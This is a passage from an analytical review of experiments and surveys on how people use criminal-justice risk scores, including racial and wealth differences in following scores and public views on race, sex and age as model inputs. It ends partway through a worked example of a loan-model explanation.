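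A smaller racial gap does not necessarily mean leniency. Suppose jurors convict 87% of Black defendants and 70% of white ones. The gap disappears if the rate for Black defendants falls to 70%, but also if the rate for white defendants rises to 87%, in which case no one is treated more leniently. Jurors may think worse of a defendant who brings race into a violent argument, whatever his race, so raising the subject can reduce bias without producing leniency.

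### Which findings would refute each explanation?

Inattention cannot explain every null result. Photographs are harder to miss than a line of text, but a photograph alone did not change the overall rate at which Mallari's workers predicted reoffending. Some of the Maryland participants noticed race and wrote that it should not count. People can also notice a brief written cue and act on it. In the bar experiment, all the participants correctly recalled the defendant's race from a line at the top of the page, and in one version it affected white jurors' judgements. But those participants read only one case, while Dressel and Farid's workers read 50, so some workers may still have overlooked the defendant's race. Asking workers for the race of the last defendant they saw would help to settle this.

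If stereotypes explain the effect of race, that effect should vary with the crime. Several experiments have found this pattern. Hunt reports that jurors tend to be harsher on Black defendants accused of violence or theft and on white defendants accused of fraud or embezzlement. Researchers could use the charges in the Broward records to check whether a race label raises predictions for Black defendants charged with robbery but not for those charged with fraud. A stereotype alone can't explain the one-point leniency towards Black defendants in Mallari's second study, but people may have overcorrected for a stereotype.

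Stereotyping combined with correction can explain harshness, leniency or no change after the fact, which makes the explanation hard to refute. A better test would be to predict who will correct and when. For example, correcting takes effort, so people under time pressure should correct less and judge Black defendants more harshly. If they were no harsher than people with plenty of time, that would be evidence against correction.

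The norm explanation would also be weaker if reminders about prejudice left a known racial gap unchanged. Sommers and Ellsworth observed this in their abandoned study, although jurors may have rejected the lawyer's accusations as unfounded. Rachlinski and colleagues describe evidence for overcorrection from a study of physicians. Overall, physicians with a stronger preference for white people on the Implicit Association Test were more likely to offer appropriate treatment to white patients than to Black patients with the same diagnosis. But among the 67 who had some idea of the study's purpose, those with a stronger white preference were more likely to recommend treatment for Black patients. The researchers did not randomly assign who knew the purpose, so the 67 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

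If photographs humanise defendants, adding one should soften judgements of defendants of every race, even when people already know the defendant's race. Mallari's results mostly count against this explanation, since adding a photograph to a label lowered predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones. The harsher predictions for profiles with faces in the second study are weaker evidence against it, because of the "Image Unavailable" icon.

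Seeing a face can also strengthen a stereotype. Jennifer Eberhardt and colleagues studied capital cases in Philadelphia in which a Black defendant had a white victim. Defendants whom raters judged to look more stereotypically Black were more likely to have been sentenced to death. A study could isolate any humanising effect of photographs by telling all participants the defendant's race, showing only half of them a photograph, and comparing the photograph's effect for Black and white defendants.

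## Do people follow a risk score differently for different groups?

People can rely heavily on a risk score for one defendant and discount it for another. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), scores higher than participants' own estimates raised their predictions more for Black defendants than for white ones. A second experiment by Green and Chen had a similar result, but *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) found no racial difference. All three experiments showed race to every participant, so they can reveal unequal use of scores but not the effect of showing race. In the clearest example of unequal use, an experiment with judges, the same risk information helped a richer defendant and hurt a poorer one.

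### How far an estimate moves towards a score

Suppose a participant reads Daniel Reed's profile and puts his chance of a new arrest at 40%. The screen then shows a score of 60%, and she changes her estimate to 52%. Researchers measure the score's *influence* as the share of the distance she has moved:

influence = (revised estimate − unaided estimate) / (score − unaided estimate) = (52 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.6.

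An influence of 0 means she ignored the score, and 1 means she copied it. Now suppose she reads about a white defendant with the same record. She again starts at 40% and sees a score of 60%, but raises her estimate only to 46%. The influence is 0.3, and her estimates for two men with identical records and scores differ by six points.

People who move their estimates towards a score are not necessarily biased, because the score may be more accurate than they are. But anchoring can move them further if they see the score first. For example, a participant who first sees a score of 60% may decide it is too high but lower her estimate only to 55%. If she would have settled on 52% after making her own estimate first, anchoring has added three points. Researchers can detect this only by varying whether people see the score before or after they make a first estimate, since someone who has already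 seen the score can no longer give an unaided one.

### Green and Chen's first experiment

Green and Chen built a risk score from Department of Justice records of felony defendants. It used age, type of offence, earlier arrests, earlier convictions and earlier failures to appear in court, but not race or sex. In June 2018, 554 people on Mechanical Turk each read profiles of 25 defendants. They estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each defendant would be arrested or miss court if released before trial. Every profile gave the defendant's race and sex along with the five facts used in the score. The researchers randomly assigned 304 people to see the score as well, while the other 250 did not.

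Nobody judged the same defendant both with and without a score. Green and Chen therefore used the average answer of the group without scores as the unaided estimate for each defendant, and the average answer of the group with scores as the revised estimate. They left out 112 of the 500 defendants because the score was within five points of the unaided average, and such a small gap would have made the formula unstable.

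| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence when the score was higher than the unaided estimate** | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| **Average rise in predicted risk in those cases** | 7.5 points | 6.3 points |
| **Influence when the score was lower** | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| **Average fall in predicted risk in those cases** | 14 points | 14 points |
| **Predictions above the score** | 30.0% | 22.0% |
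| **Predictions below the score** | 29.2% | 37.2% |

When the score was higher, the difference in influence was statistically significant (p = 0.02), with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.25. Measured in points of predicted risk, the difference was only 1.2 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). The influence figures are also noisy. Each unaided average came from about 12 people, and if their answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average would have a standard error of nearly 6 points. That is large compared with the gap between the score and the unaided average, which was typically only 11 points when the score was higher.

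Green and Chen conclude that using the score led to higher predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The second half of that claim rests on the last two rows of the table, because low scores reduced predictions equally for both groups. But those rows don't isolate people's response to the score. By the definition of influence,

revised estimate − score = (1 − influence) × (unaided estimate − score).

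Suppose people's unaided estimates are 10 points above the score for Black defendants and equal to it for white defendants. If the score had an influence of 0.6 for both groups, final predictions would be 4 points above the score for Black defendants and still equal to it for white defendants. People would have used the score equally for both groups, and the score would have reduced a racial gap already present in their unaided estimates.

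In their own analysis, Green and Chen also found that a defendant's race did not significantly predict departures from the score after they accounted for the rest of the profile. Participants more often rated the risk above the score when defendants were younger, were accused of violence or had longer records. Black defendants in the sample had longer records on average. The model had already used age, charge and record, so participants were in effect counting them twice.

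Seeing the score also reduced errors for both groups. The overall false positive rate, counting any prediction over 50% as a prediction of trouble, fell from 17.7% to 14.8%. If everyone had copied the score, it would have been 10.1%. Participants achieved about 39% of that possible improvement for both Black and white defendants. But the racial gap remained large. Among participants who saw the score, the false positive rate was 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants.

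### What happened when people predicted first

In their second experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen recruited 1,156 people to judge 40 defendants each. They randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions. One version had no score. The other five showed the score on its own, as an answer already filled in, after the participant had made a first prediction, with an explanation, or with feedback on what the defendant had actually done. Every profile again included race and sex. Another 732 people judged loan applicants, but Green and Chen could not compare groups because the loan records did not include race.

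When the score appeared on its own and was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones (p = 0.001). Scores above the unaided estimate had more influence for Black defendants in all five versions, and the difference was significant in three. Scores below it reduced predictions slightly more for white defendants in every version, but that difference was significant only when people had predicted first, and even then it was just 0.05.

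The gap in upward influence was 0.07 when people made a prediction before seeing the score, compared with 0.38 when the score appeared on its own. Predicting first therefore seemed to reduce the bias by 81.5%, but Green and Chen calculated the two figures differently. For people who predicted first, they used each person's first answer as the unaided estimate. For everyone else, they used the average answer of the group that saw no score.

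The second method can produce extreme values when the score is close to the unaided average. If the unaided average for a defendant is 34% and the score is 40%, a participant who answers 40% has an influence of 1 and one who answers 30% has an influence of −0.67, so a single 10-point step changes the influence by 1.67. When people predict first, their answers and the score are all multiples of ten, so the smallest possible distance is ten points and one step can change the influence by at most 1. This may explain why the 0.07 gap had a p-value below 0.0001 while the much larger 0.38 gap, from a group of similar size, had a p-value of 0.001. The change in method could also account for some of the reduction.

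Departures from the score are easier to compare, because Green and Chen calculated them the same way for every version. When people saw only the score, their predictions relative to it were 2.3 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The gap was 0.6 points when people predicted first, and widest, at 4.1 points, when they received feedback. Predicting first also produced the most accurate answers, so there is reasonable evidence in its favour, even if the 81.5% figure overstates the benefit.

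### A later experiment without the racial difference

Fogliato and colleagues used records from Pennsylvania to test anchoring and racial differences. Each of their 531 participants read about 40 offenders, predicted whether each would be arrested again within three years, and estimated the probability. For the first 14 offenders, participants saw no risk score and learned after each answer whether the offender had been rearrested. For the next 25, they saw a score and got no feedback. The researchers randomly assigned 271 people to predict before seeing each score and 260 to see the score together with the profile.

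If people anchor on a score, those who see it at once should finish closer to it. The opposite happened:

| | Average distance from the score |
|---|---|
| **People who predicted first, before seeing the score** | 18.8 points |
| **The same people after seeing the score** | 13.3 points |
| **People who saw the score at once** | 16.1 points |

One explanation from Fogliato and colleagues is that people want to show they are thinking for themselves. Someone who sees the score before answering may depart from it to avoid seeming to copy, while someone who has already answered independently can comfortably accept it. The order made no difference to the "yes" and "no" answers, which disagreed with the score 34.6% of the time in both groups.

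Fogliato and colleagues found that the score had about the same influence on estimates for Black and white offenders. They also looked separately at cases in which the score was higher than the unaided estimate, where Green and Chen had found their racial difference, and found no difference there either. However, they had set a strict significance threshold of 0.001 in advance, and they report only that the p-values were above it. Green and Chen's first result would not have met that threshold either.

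The null result is still informative because the sample was large. Fogliato and colleagues collected 6,775 revised estimates from the 271 people who predicted first, close to the 7,440 in the matching version of Green and Chen's second experiment. If answers varied about as much in both studies, Fogliato and colleagues would more likely than not have detected a gap of 0.07, and almost certainly one of 0.38.

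The two teams also differed in whether their models used race, which may matter. Fogliato and colleagues included it because versions without it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to Black ones. They told participants that the tool had all the information on the screen and more, so a participant who believed that race predicts arrest had less reason to adjust further for it. Green and Chen left race out of their models, and some of their participants may have tried to adjust for it themselves. In the second experiment, 4.4% of participants reported considering race and 2.2% reported trying to ignore it.

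The score influenced predictions about Black and white offenders equally, but the predictions still differed. Fogliato's participants, who saw the score, predicted a new arrest for 70% of Black offenders and 52% of white offenders, while the rearrest rates in the records were 51% and 37%. Their false positive rates were 61% for Black offenders and 47% for white offenders.

### Why these experiments don't show the effect of displaying race

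Green and Chen randomised whether people saw a score, and Fogliato and colleagues randomised when they saw it. Neither team randomised whether people saw race, and neither showed the same record with different races. The defendants were real people, and the Black and white defendants had different histories. In Green and Chen's second sample, for example, Black defendants had an average of 4.6 earlier arrests and white defendants 2.2.

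The first row of the next table gives the upward influence Green and Chen measured in their first experiment. The other rows are invented examples of what the results might be if race were hidden, depending on why people treated the two groups differently.

| Version | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race shown (measured)** | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| **Race hidden, if people had reacted to race** | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
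| **Race hidden, if people had reacted to criminal records** | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| **Race hidden, if seeing race had made people more careful** | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Hiding race could remove the gap, leave it unchanged or widen it, and the measured row is compatible with all three.

Green and Chen do provide some indirect evidence that people reacted to race. Race still predicted upward influence in a regression that accounted for the defendant's other demographic details, criminal background, and the distance between the score and the unaided estimate. Participants knew nothing about the defendants beyond the profile, so if the regression captured everything else in it correctly, the race label must have caused the remaining difference. But a linear regression can easily get this wrong. For instance, if people react much more strongly to a tenth conviction than to a second, some of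 that reaction could appear as an effect of race.

Mallari and colleagues' second study showed the same records with the person's race given as Black, given as white, or left out. Researchers could directly test whether people follow a risk score differently by race if they repeated this design and added a score to a random selection of the profiles.

### Judges, wealth and the same risk information

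A change in a prediction doesn't necessarily change a decision. In the Pennsylvania records that Fogliato and colleagues used, judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although the two groups were rearrested at similar rates (47% and 45%). Judges were punishing the seriousness of the offence, which has little to do with the risk that a score predicts.

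Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, studied sentencing decisions directly. They randomly assigned 340 judges to one of four versions of a drug case. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and the file either contained risk information or did not. Everything else was the same. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the probability that a judge chose jail or prison rather than probation:

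| | No risk information | Risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Richer defendant** | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |
| **Poorer defendant** | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |

Judges were more lenient towards the poorer man when they had no risk information, but towards the richer man when they had it. The effect of risk information differed by 30.5 points between the two men. If about 85 judges read each version, the 95% interval for that difference runs from 9.5 to 51.5, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Skeem and colleagues had tentatively expected no such difference.

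They believe the risk information changed how the judges interpreted poverty. A judge may see a hard life as a partial excuse for a past crime when thinking about blame, but as a reason to expect another crime when thinking about risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, raise a similar concern that scores may make officials focus on reducing risk at the expense of other goals. The sentences the judges gave can't confirm this explanation on their own. Judges may have thought the poorer man was more dangerous than his score implied, or they may have thought the two men equally dangerous and excused the richer one because he had more to lose.

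This is stronger evidence of unequal use than the racial comparisons, because the researchers randomised both the defendant's wealth and the risk information. They did not vary race. Every version of the case showed the defendant's education and job, so the experiment measures the effect of changing his wealth but cannot measure the effect of showing it to judges. The researchers also chose a case in which the risk was moderate to high and either probation or incarceration was plausible. Judges would have less room to treat the two men differently in clearer cases.

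### What happens in real courts

Field studies of race have had mixed results. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores in pretrial decisions. Green and Chen cite one analysis that found no effect on racial disparities there and another, by Albright, that found an increase. They also cite evidence that judges in Broward County penalised Black defendants more harshly than white ones for crossing into a higher risk category. This is similar to the unequal influence they found in their own experiments, but Black and white defendants near a cut-off can differ in ways that don't appear in court records.

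Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied when Virginia judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that judges' bias against racial groups other than their own may be responsible. Judges may also be responding to facts that the researchers don't have. In a 2025 study of 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues collected extra details from case reports and found that the judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, though such an address only weakly predicted misconduct. If out-of-state addresses are more common in one racial group, these judges will override the algorithm unequally by race even if they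 ignore race.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a 2024 review of 21 articles that found little evidence that risk tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently. Few of the studies were of high quality, according to the review.

The best field evidence comes from the first randomised trial of a risk tool in a court. Judges received the Public Safety Assessment for a random selection of bail hearings (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). When a judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation, the recommendation tended to be harsher, so following it more closely for Black defendants would usually have meant treating them more severely. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, sets out a method for testing whether the recommendations made decisions fairer.

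Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. Receiving the recommendations did not significantly change false positive or false negative rates, and this held across race and gender. The trial randomised the score but not what judges knew about the defendant's race, so it has the same limitation as the online experiments. With 1,891 cases, it was also too small to detect subtle racial differences. The main outcomes occurred in about 30% of cases, so if the cases were evenly divided between two racial groups, the 95% interval for a difference in the tool's effect between the groups would extend at least 8 percentage points either side of the estimate.

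## Do people accept race, sex or age as inputs to a risk score?

Most people say that a risk score should not use race. They object less to sex and least to age. But many change their answer when they read that leaving out race or sex could overstate the risk of Black or female defendants. So their objection seems to rest partly on a guess about consequences, although a large share of people also appear to object to using race on principle.

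### Approving of an input and reacting to a label

Nguyen and colleagues asked 234 people to judge the 14 pairs of defendants and then say which features a model should use. Of these participants, 91.5% approved of using criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. Each person answered once, so the 95% intervals are fairly narrow: 29% to 42% for age, 13% to 22% for sex and 3% to 9% for race. Yet showing race on the screen had made no detectable difference to the same participants' fairness votes.

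The two results are compatible because knowing that people disapprove of an input doesn't tell us how they will react to seeing it. Someone who thinks race is irrelevant to risk has good reason to ignore the label and vote as they would have without it, so a study could find no effect of showing race even if people strongly disapprove of using it. Another person with the same view might assume that the model used race and call every score unfair.

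The two questions are easy to confuse because "race-blind" can describe a model that does not use race or a screen that does not show it. Reviewers also group the two kinds of study together. For example, six of the perceived fairness studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed concerned input features. If a designer reads that 94% of people reject race as an input and responds by removing it from the screen, the model stays the same.

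Nguyen and colleagues recommend using age and sex to determine which defendants are similar in a fairness check, although most of their participants rejected both as inputs. This would make the check less likely to flag a model that gives different scores to a man and a woman with the same record. Many of the people who rejected sex as an input would presumably want that model flagged.

### Age above sex, and sex above race

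Other surveys have found the same order. *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016) asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers whether it was fair to use each of nine features from the Broward County records. *Evidence-based sentencing* (Scurich and Monahan, 2016) asked more than 600 people, weighted to represent the United States population, about shorter sentences for older, female or white offenders, all else being equal.

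| Survey | What the figures count | Age | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2016** | People who called the feature fair to use | 44% | 26% | 21% |
| **Scurich and Monahan** | People open to using it in sentencing | Over 75% | Almost 50% | Under 25% |
| **Nguyen and colleagues** | People who said a model should use it | 35.5% | 17.5% | 6.0% |

Scurich and Monahan's figures may be higher because being open to a possibility is a weaker commitment than saying that a model should use a feature. Their question also named the group that would benefit, so a person could reject shorter sentences for white offenders because the proposal favours white people, without believing that race must never count.

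American courts also treat race most strictly, then sex, then age. They apply "strict scrutiny" to government policies that classify people by race, so such a policy must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Classifications by sex face an intermediate test, and those by age need only a rational basis. Survey respondents may have absorbed these legal norms, or judges and the public may share a moral intuition.

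*Infection control for third-party benefit*, an ethics paper that draws on criminal justice, sets out rival accounts of when it is wrong to treat people worse because of a group they belong to. On one account, a history of oppression against the group matters. This fits the ranking better than the intuition that people should not suffer for what they cannot control, since young people as a group have no history comparable to that of Black Americans. Lack of control can't explain the ranking, because people choose neither their race nor their age.

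People may also see age as more relevant to crime. Some of the Maryland participants justified unequal labels by saying that younger people are less mature. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 people about ten kinds of information in the COMPAS questionnaire, such as a defendant's friends or school grades. In a pilot survey, participants cited relevance in 74% of their answers about why a feature was fair or unfair to use. They cited reliability, and whether the feature causes crime, in more than 40%. The ten features did not include race, sex or age.

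People who accept age as an input because it predicts crime are also accepting higher risk scores for the young. Youth is one of the factors that raise a risk score most, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency, according to *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence*.

### Politics and experience of a bail hearing

Conservatives tend to be more accepting than liberals of the features used in a risk score. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues had 329 Americans rate eight features for use in bail decisions, from 1 to 7. The average rating rose by 0.24 points for each step on a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point between the extremes. The rise per step was 0.19 for race, 0.22 for age and 0.10 for sex, though the result for sex was not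 statistically significant. Respondents of every political leaning ranked the features in nearly the same order. An earlier survey by some of the same researchers, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), also found that very liberal respondents were more critical than very conservative ones.

Scurich and Monahan, by contrast, found that political outlook had little or no consistent relation to views on using these features in sentencing.

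Respondents who had attended a bail hearing objected more than others to using a defendant's juvenile record, rating juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower and juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. Their ratings of race, sex and age did not differ significantly from other respondents' ratings. But only about 48 respondents had attended a hearing, and the 95% interval for race runs from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The researchers estimated 80 associations between features and personal characteristics, so about four would have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The evidence on juvenile records is stronger than that threshold requires, but the finding needs to be replicated.

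### How a model that ignores sex can overstate women's risk

Leaving a feature such as sex out of a model can lead to harsher treatment of the group people want to protect. Women reoffend less often than men. *A proven reoffending study of individuals* found this among people under public protection supervision in England and Wales, and much earlier research had found it elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women reoffend.

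| | Number | Reoffend | Score if the model ignores sex | Score if the model uses sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 800 | 400 | 46% | 50% |
| **Women** | 200 | 60 | 46% | 30% |

A model that ignores sex cannot tell these people apart, so it gives all of them the overall rate, 460 / 1,000. It overstates women's risk by

share of men × (men's rate − women's rate) = 0.8 × (50 − 30) = 16 points,

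and understates men's risk by 4 points. The error for women grows as their share of defendants shrinks, because men then dominate the average.

The effect of including sex in the model depends on the court's cut-off. If the court detains everyone with a score above 40%, it detains all 200 women under the model that ignores sex, including 140 who would not have reoffended, and none of them under the model that uses sex. If the cut-off is 48%, the women go free under either model, but using sex means detaining 800 men who would otherwise be released.

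*Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) presents the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's argument for including race. If police arrest Black men for minor offences that they overlook in white men, three earlier arrests are weaker evidence of danger for a Black man than for a white man. A model that ignores race would therefore overstate the Black man's risk.

But a model can correct for biased policing only if the same bias does not distort the outcome it learns to predict. Suppose that among men with three earlier arrests, 30% of Black men and 40% of white men commit another crime. If police arrest 60% of the Black reoffenders and 40% of the white ones, then 18% of the Black men (0.30 × 0.60) and 16% of the white men (0.40 × 0.40) are arrested again. A model trained on arrests would rate the Black men as riskier if it could use race, although they are less likely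 to reoffend. In the Pennsylvania data that Fogliato and colleagues used, models without race overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to Black ones, so adding race would have hurt Black offenders.

Adding race may not improve accuracy much either. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' 2016 study trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine Broward features. It measured a model's *process fairness* as the share of people who approve of every feature the model uses:

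process fairness = (people who approve of all the features) / (all the people asked).

The most accurate model was right 68.1% of the time, but only 12% of respondents approved of all its inputs. A model that used only the number of earlier offences was right 63.0% of the time, and 95% approved of that input. At most 21% of respondents could approve of all the inputs to a model that used race, however popular the other inputs were. The models that used race seem to have been right no more than 66.9% of the time, which would mean that the most accurate model did not use it.

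Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, argues that less discriminatory tools would probably predict as well as tools that use characteristics such as gender. Starr also calls the tools' predictions about individuals "wildly imprecise" and doubts that using such inputs is constitutional. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court held that using gender did not violate the right to due process, but it did not decide whether doing so violated the right to equal protection.

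Nyarko and colleagues suggest a compromise. Officials would train one model with the protected feature and one without it on past cases, and adopt the model that uses it only if that model benefits the protected group. The researchers acknowledge that courts might not permit this and that dropping the rule against such inputs could make deliberate discrimination easier to disguise. One safeguard they mention is to keep blind models as the default and demand strong evidence for any exception.

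### A short passage that changed people's answers

Nyarko and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 Americans in July 2020 to find out whether the public would accept an exception. Half considered race and the other half gender. Each respondent chose between a tool that ignored the feature and one that used it, and could prefer either "strongly" or "slightly".

Of the people who received no further information and were asked about race, 90% preferred the race-blind tool and 76% strongly preferred it. Of those asked about gender, 65% preferred the gender-blind tool. The two groups together had only 126 people. If they were the same size, the margins of error are about 7 percentage points for race and 12 for gender.

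Another 120 people first read a short summary of what "some experts" had argued. In the race version, the experts used Mayson's argument about arrests to conclude that a race-blind algorithm overestimates Black defendants' risk and so "discriminates on the basis of race". In the gender version, they explained that women are less likely than men to commit violent crimes, so a tool that ignores this difference overestimates women's risk.

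The researchers scored answers from −3, for a strong preference for the blind tool, to +3, for a strong preference for the other tool. The percentages above imply an average between −2.3 and −2.1 for race without the passage. With the passage, the average was close to zero, a shift of about two points (p < 0.001). The shift for gender was less certain (p = 0.048), and initial opposition was weaker. After reading the passage, people on average had no clear preference for either kind of tool, though many may have remained strongly opposed.

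Nyarko and colleagues repeated the test with 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers, and found similar shifts in both groups. They had expected lawyers to be more attached to blinding, since lawyers have been among its most vocal defenders. But only about 50 or 60 people in each group answered each version. If answers had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the difference between the public's shift and the computer scientists' would extend about one point either way. The study could therefore have missed a noticeable difference between how persuadable lawyers and the public are.

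Another 613 members of the public saw release rates instead of an argument. The blind tool always released half of each group. The tool that used race released between 30% and 70% of Black defendants, and the rates for Black and white defendants always added up to 100%, so if it released 70% of Black defendants, it released 30% of white defendants. Support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants released. But even when that share was 70%, support was lower than among people who had read the passage.

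### Correcting a score and favouring a group

The passage presented race as a way to correct a mistaken score. People respond differently when an algorithm simply favours a disadvantaged group. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, tested this with 598 Americans who read about hiring and 595 who read about bail.

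All participants read about an algorithm trained on past human decisions. One group learned nothing more. The others learned that, among people with similar records, the algorithm was more likely to recommend members of historically marginalised groups ("affirmative"), more likely to recommend members of privileged groups ("discriminatory"), or equally likely to recommend everyone ("fair"). The descriptions did not use the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory", and they named no groups, so participants had to imagine who benefited.

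Participants rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6. In hiring, the fair algorithm scored 1.2 points higher than the affirmative one, which scored 0.9 points higher than the discriminatory one. In bail, the fair algorithm scored 2.0 points higher than the affirmative one, and the affirmative and discriminatory algorithms' scores did not differ significantly.

Race affected views of the affirmative algorithm in bail. Participants who were not white rated it 0.79 points fairer than white participants did, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.3. They also trusted and supported it more. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other algorithms. Lima and colleagues conclude that racial minorities favoured the affirmative algorithm as much as the fair one, but their tables suggest otherwise. If about a third of participants in each group were not white, as in the whole sample, the published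 differences imply roughly these gaps:

| Fairness ratings in bail | White participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair algorithm minus affirmative** | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| **Affirmative algorithm minus discriminatory** | −0.2 points | 1.1 points |

White participants saw little difference in fairness between favouring the marginalised and favouring the privileged. Other participants saw a clear difference but still considered equal treatment fairer than either.

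In hiring, the racial difference on the affirmative algorithm was only 0.26 points and not significant. Lima and colleagues suggest that race comes to mind more readily in criminal justice. The contrast between the two settings is uncertain for fairness (0.53 points, standard error 0.40) but clearer for trust (0.96 points, standard error 0.39).

Some participants first read two paragraphs about the history of discrimination in hiring or bail. In the bail study, these participants rated existing bail decisions 0.56 points less fair than participants who hadn't read the history. But reading it had no significant effect on ratings of any algorithm, including the affirmative one.

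### A principle, or a guess about consequences?

People may reject race as an input because they think judging someone by race is wrong in itself, or because they expect it to hurt Black defendants. Those who object for the second reason should change their view if they learn that using race would help Black defendants. Nyarko and colleagues favour this second explanation for a large share of the public.

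Their best evidence is that support for using race rose with the number of Black defendants released. They found that people who knew nothing about the effects answered almost exactly like people who had learned that using race would mean fewer releases for Black defendants. This suggests that people assume harm unless told otherwise. But someone who opposes using race on principle would also give the same answer in both cases. And when 76% already choose the most negative answer, learning about the harm can't lower the average much further.

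People's own explanations suggest that they object on principle. Nyarko and colleagues had participants choose between two reasons for leaving out race or gender. Only 25% of those without extra information chose the reason about worse outcomes for Black or female defendants, and most of the rest chose the statement that it is wrong to categorise people this way. Participants who chose the principle still became more favourable to using race or gender after reading the passage, though less so than those who chose outcomes, so people don't always treat a principle they state as absolute.

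Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' 2016 survey gives a rough idea of how many people still object to these inputs. Respondents also said whether a feature would be fair to use if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to receive a high-risk assessment.

| Called fair to use | No information | If more accurate | If it raises Black people's risk relative to white people's |
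|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier offences** | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| **Age** | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| **Sex** | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| **Race** | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Twice as many people accepted race as an input when it made the score more accurate, but 58% still rejected it. These people are the most likely to object on principle, although some may have doubted that greater accuracy would help Black defendants. A 2020 survey by Harrison and colleagues, summarised by Nyarko and colleagues, also found that people generally preferred a model without race, even when leaving race out led to unequal accuracy or unequal chances of bail. They were split when using race would equalise false positive rates.

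Both explanations may understate how much accuracy matters to people. The passage about Black defendants said that a blind tool misjudges risk, and many people who then preferred to use race wrote that it would improve predictions. Almost none mentioned releasing more Black defendants. Lima's affirmative algorithm favoured some people over others with similar records, and its description didn't suggest that the records were misleading. If people mainly want each defendant judged correctly, they could accept race in the first case and reject it in the second. This would also explain why an argument about misleading arrests persuaded people more than a promise of a 70% release rate, though a 30% release rate for white defendants may have put some people off.

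The passage combined an appeal to experts, a claim about accuracy and a claim about harm to Black defendants, so the experiment can't show which of them changed people's minds. A better test would independently vary whether using race makes the scores more accurate and whether it leads to the release of more or fewer Black defendants. People who care about outcomes should respond to the release rate even when accuracy stays the same, while people who object to using race on principle should reject it in every version.

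## What changes when people can see that the model used the feature?

People who learn that a model counted an applicant's sex tend to rate the model as less fair, but they don't reliably correct its decisions. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) found that explanations naming sex lowered ratings of a loan model's fairness but also led people to turn down more women. When the model used attendance at a women's college instead of sex, explanations alone did not alert people to the bias. Listing race and sex in a profile reveals even less about how the model uses them. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used profiles that listed both and a model that failed every Black man and passed everyone else. None of their 83 participants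 fully worked out the rule.

### A loan prediction taken apart

A *feature-based explanation* lists facts about a person that a model used and how much each one raised or lowered the prediction. Goyal and colleagues took their explanations from a logistic regression, a model that adds up one number for each fact and turns the total into a probability. Suppose an applicant named Ana Ruiz wants to borrow $4,800, and the model must predict whether she will repay on time.

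| Fact about the applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|
| **Employed** | +0.4 |
| **Loan of $4,800** | −0.1 |
| **Wants to combine existing debts** | −0.1 |
| **Works as a teacher's aide** | −0.1 |
| **Female** | −0.4 |
| **Total** | −0.3 |

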